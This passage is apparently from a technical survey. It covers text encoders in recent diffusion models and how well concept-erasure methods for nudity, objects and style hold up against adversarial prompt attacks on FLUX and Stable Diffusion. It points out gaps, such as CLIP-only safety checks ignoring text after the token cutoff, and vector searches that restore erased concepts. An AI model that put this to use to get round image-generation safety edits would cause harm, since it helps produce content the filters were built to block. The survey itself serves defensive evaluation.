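The tests behind this dispute mostly used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose only text encoder is CLIP. Later models added other encoders, and still later ones dropped CLIP.

| Model | Text encoder | Width of each vector | Length limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL (2023) | CLIP ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 768 + 1,280 | 77 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | the same two, plus T5-XXL | 2,048 for CLIP, 4,096 for T5 | 77 each |
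| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | the same three | the same | 77 for CLIP, 256 for T5 |
| FLUX.1-dev (2024) | CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL | 768 and 4,096 | 77 and 512 |
| SANA 1.5 (2025) | Gemma 2, a language model | 2,304 | 300 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model | 3,584 | 1,024 |
| FLUX.2-dev (2025) | Mistral Small 3, a vision-language model | 15,360, from three layers | 512 |

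SDXL joins the outputs of its two CLIP encoders side by side, so each position has 2,048 numbers. Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5, a Google model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. Stable Diffusion 3 pads the joined CLIP vectors with zeros to match the length of T5's vectors, then puts the two sequences end to end. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, uses only the pooled embedding from CLIP and takes the rest of its text input from T5.

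Searching vectors and searching text differ more when a model has two kinds of encoder. FLUX.1 gives CLIP and T5 the same prompt, so a token search has to find one text that works in both vocabularies, while a vector search can give the two encoders inputs that no single text would produce. CLIP's tokenizer also ignores capitalization, and the software cuts off its input after 75 tokens, while T5 distinguishes capitals and accepts longer prompts. A safety check that uses only the CLIP embedding would therefore miss anything after the cutoff.

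Several findings from version 1.x, including the 77-token limit and the influence of repeated end-of-text rows, depend on CLIP or on how that version uses it. Even SDXL's second tokenizer pads with exclamation marks instead of end-of-text tokens, the same token that Kim and No used to stop memorised prompts from reproducing training images. CLIP's training optimised one vector, but the U-Net receives 77. This mismatch disappears with T5 and language models, which learn to predict text from their outputs at many positions. A prompt's CLIP similarity to a picture is also an even less direct proxy for what FLUX.2 would generate, since FLUX.2 doesn't use CLIP.

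The relaxation bound, the risk of local minima and the problems with projecting onto the nearest token apply to any text encoder that a gradient can pass through. Experiments on a BERT-style encoder, GPT-2 and SANA 1.5 support this for encoders other than CLIP. Runware offers embeddings only for its models with a CLIP text encoder, but the SANA results show that the method itself is not limited to CLIP.

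Larger encoder outputs give an optimiser even more room to put the concept into the vectors. In FLUX.1-dev, T5's output can have $512\times4{,}096$, or about 2.1 million, numbers, which is eight times as many as the 262,144 in the latent of a 1,024 × 1,024 picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the encoder output was 3.6 times as large as the latent. A control model that never learned the concept is therefore more important when the optimiser can change all of T5's output.

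### Erasure on flow-matching models

Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models also replaced noise prediction with flow matching. The noisy latent is a straight-line mixture of picture and noise, and the network learns the velocity, the direction from one to the other:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\epsilon,\qquad L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert(\epsilon-z_0)-v_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

This loss is still a smooth function of $c$, so textual inversion and the other vector searches work as before, with the velocity error in place of the noise error. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses the same notation for both kinds of model and studies how to erase a concept and how to bring it back.

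Erasure methods carry over less easily to these newer models, which use a transformer in place of the U-Net. The transformer processes text and image together, so the text vectors change from layer to layer. Methods such as UCE edit separate cross-attention weights, which have no exact counterpart in these models. In October 2025, *Erased, But Not Forgotten* reported that no systematic benchmark existed for how robust erasure is in FLUX.

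*FlowErase-RL* (2026) provides some of the missing numbers for FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. In its own method, the model generates a group of finished pictures for each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To erase nudity, the program gives higher scores to pictures that a detector classifies as safe and that match a harmless version of the prompt, as measured by CLIP. Some training batches use unrelated prompts to preserve the model's other abilities.

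The table compares it with ESD and two methods designed for flow matching, EraseAnything and DVE. Each figure is the number of exposed body parts that a second detector found, as a percentage of the number for the unedited model. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they are not the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Method | Ordinary user prompts | MMA | Ring-A-Bell, 77 tokens | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
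|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 70 | 30 | 61 | 37 | 71 |
| EraseAnything | 60 | 25 | 21 | 20 | 87 |
| DVE | 33 | 37 | 26 | 12 | 33 |
| FlowErase-RL | 9 | 3 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

FlowErase-RL has the lowest figure in every column, but many of the body parts counted are harmless. Of the 602 detected in the unedited model's pictures for ordinary prompts, 369 were armpits or bellies. The fall in detections of female breasts, from 188 to 13, is more convincing. Detections of male genitals rose from 4 to 11, though the numbers are small enough that this may be chance.

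EraseAnything's results range from 20 per cent with P4D to 87 per cent with UnlearnDiffAtk, so testing with a single attack could have been very misleading. It also matters how each attack found its prompts, because prompts reused from Stable Diffusion would be an easier test to pass than prompts found by searching on the edited FLUX model.

ESD's poor showing may have a simple cause. The experiments used a guidance scale of 1, the default for this model. ESD relies on guidance to amplify its push away from the concept, and a scale of 1 adds no amplification. (The negative prompt has no effect at this scale either, because its prediction cancels out of the formula.)

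The paper's tests on objects used only plain prompts such as "an image of a church". Each score is a percentage of the unedited model's accuracy.

| Method | Erased object | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 55 | 55 |
| EraseAnything | 79 | 72 |
| DVE | 4 | 19 |
| FlowErase-RL | 1 | 98 |

ESD damaged the other objects as much as the one it was meant to erase, and DVE removed nearly everything. FlowErase-RL was much more selective when erasing one object, but after it had erased five, the score for the remaining objects was 71 per cent. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) addresses this problem by training a separate model to forget each concept and then combining what they learned into a single LoRA. Anyone who receives that LoRA as a separate file can choose not to load it.

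The results for Van Gogh's style don't distinguish the methods. A classifier recognised the style for two to four of the 50 prompts, depending on the method. There is no score for the unedited model, so it isn't clear how often FLUX.1 Schnell produced a recognisable Van Gogh style before editing.

FlowErase-RL also reduced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 743 detected body parts to 29, but it damaged that model's outputs much more than FLUX's. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the FID rose from 34.9 to 56.4 and the CLIPScore fell from 33.1 to 28.4. On FLUX, the FID hardly changed and the CLIPScore rose from 31.3 to 32.6, probably in part because the training rewards CLIP similarity directly. The paper suggests that the older model was damaged more because it is smaller. If so, results on version 1.4 may exaggerate how much erasure has to damage a model.

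All the attacks in this comparison produce text prompts. Beerens and colleagues directly compared vector and token search on an edited Stable Diffusion 1.4, but similar comparisons on the same edited flow-matching model are hard to find. For FLUX.1, such a comparison should search T5's vectors and CLIP's pooled embedding both separately and together, because an edit might block attacks through one but not the other.
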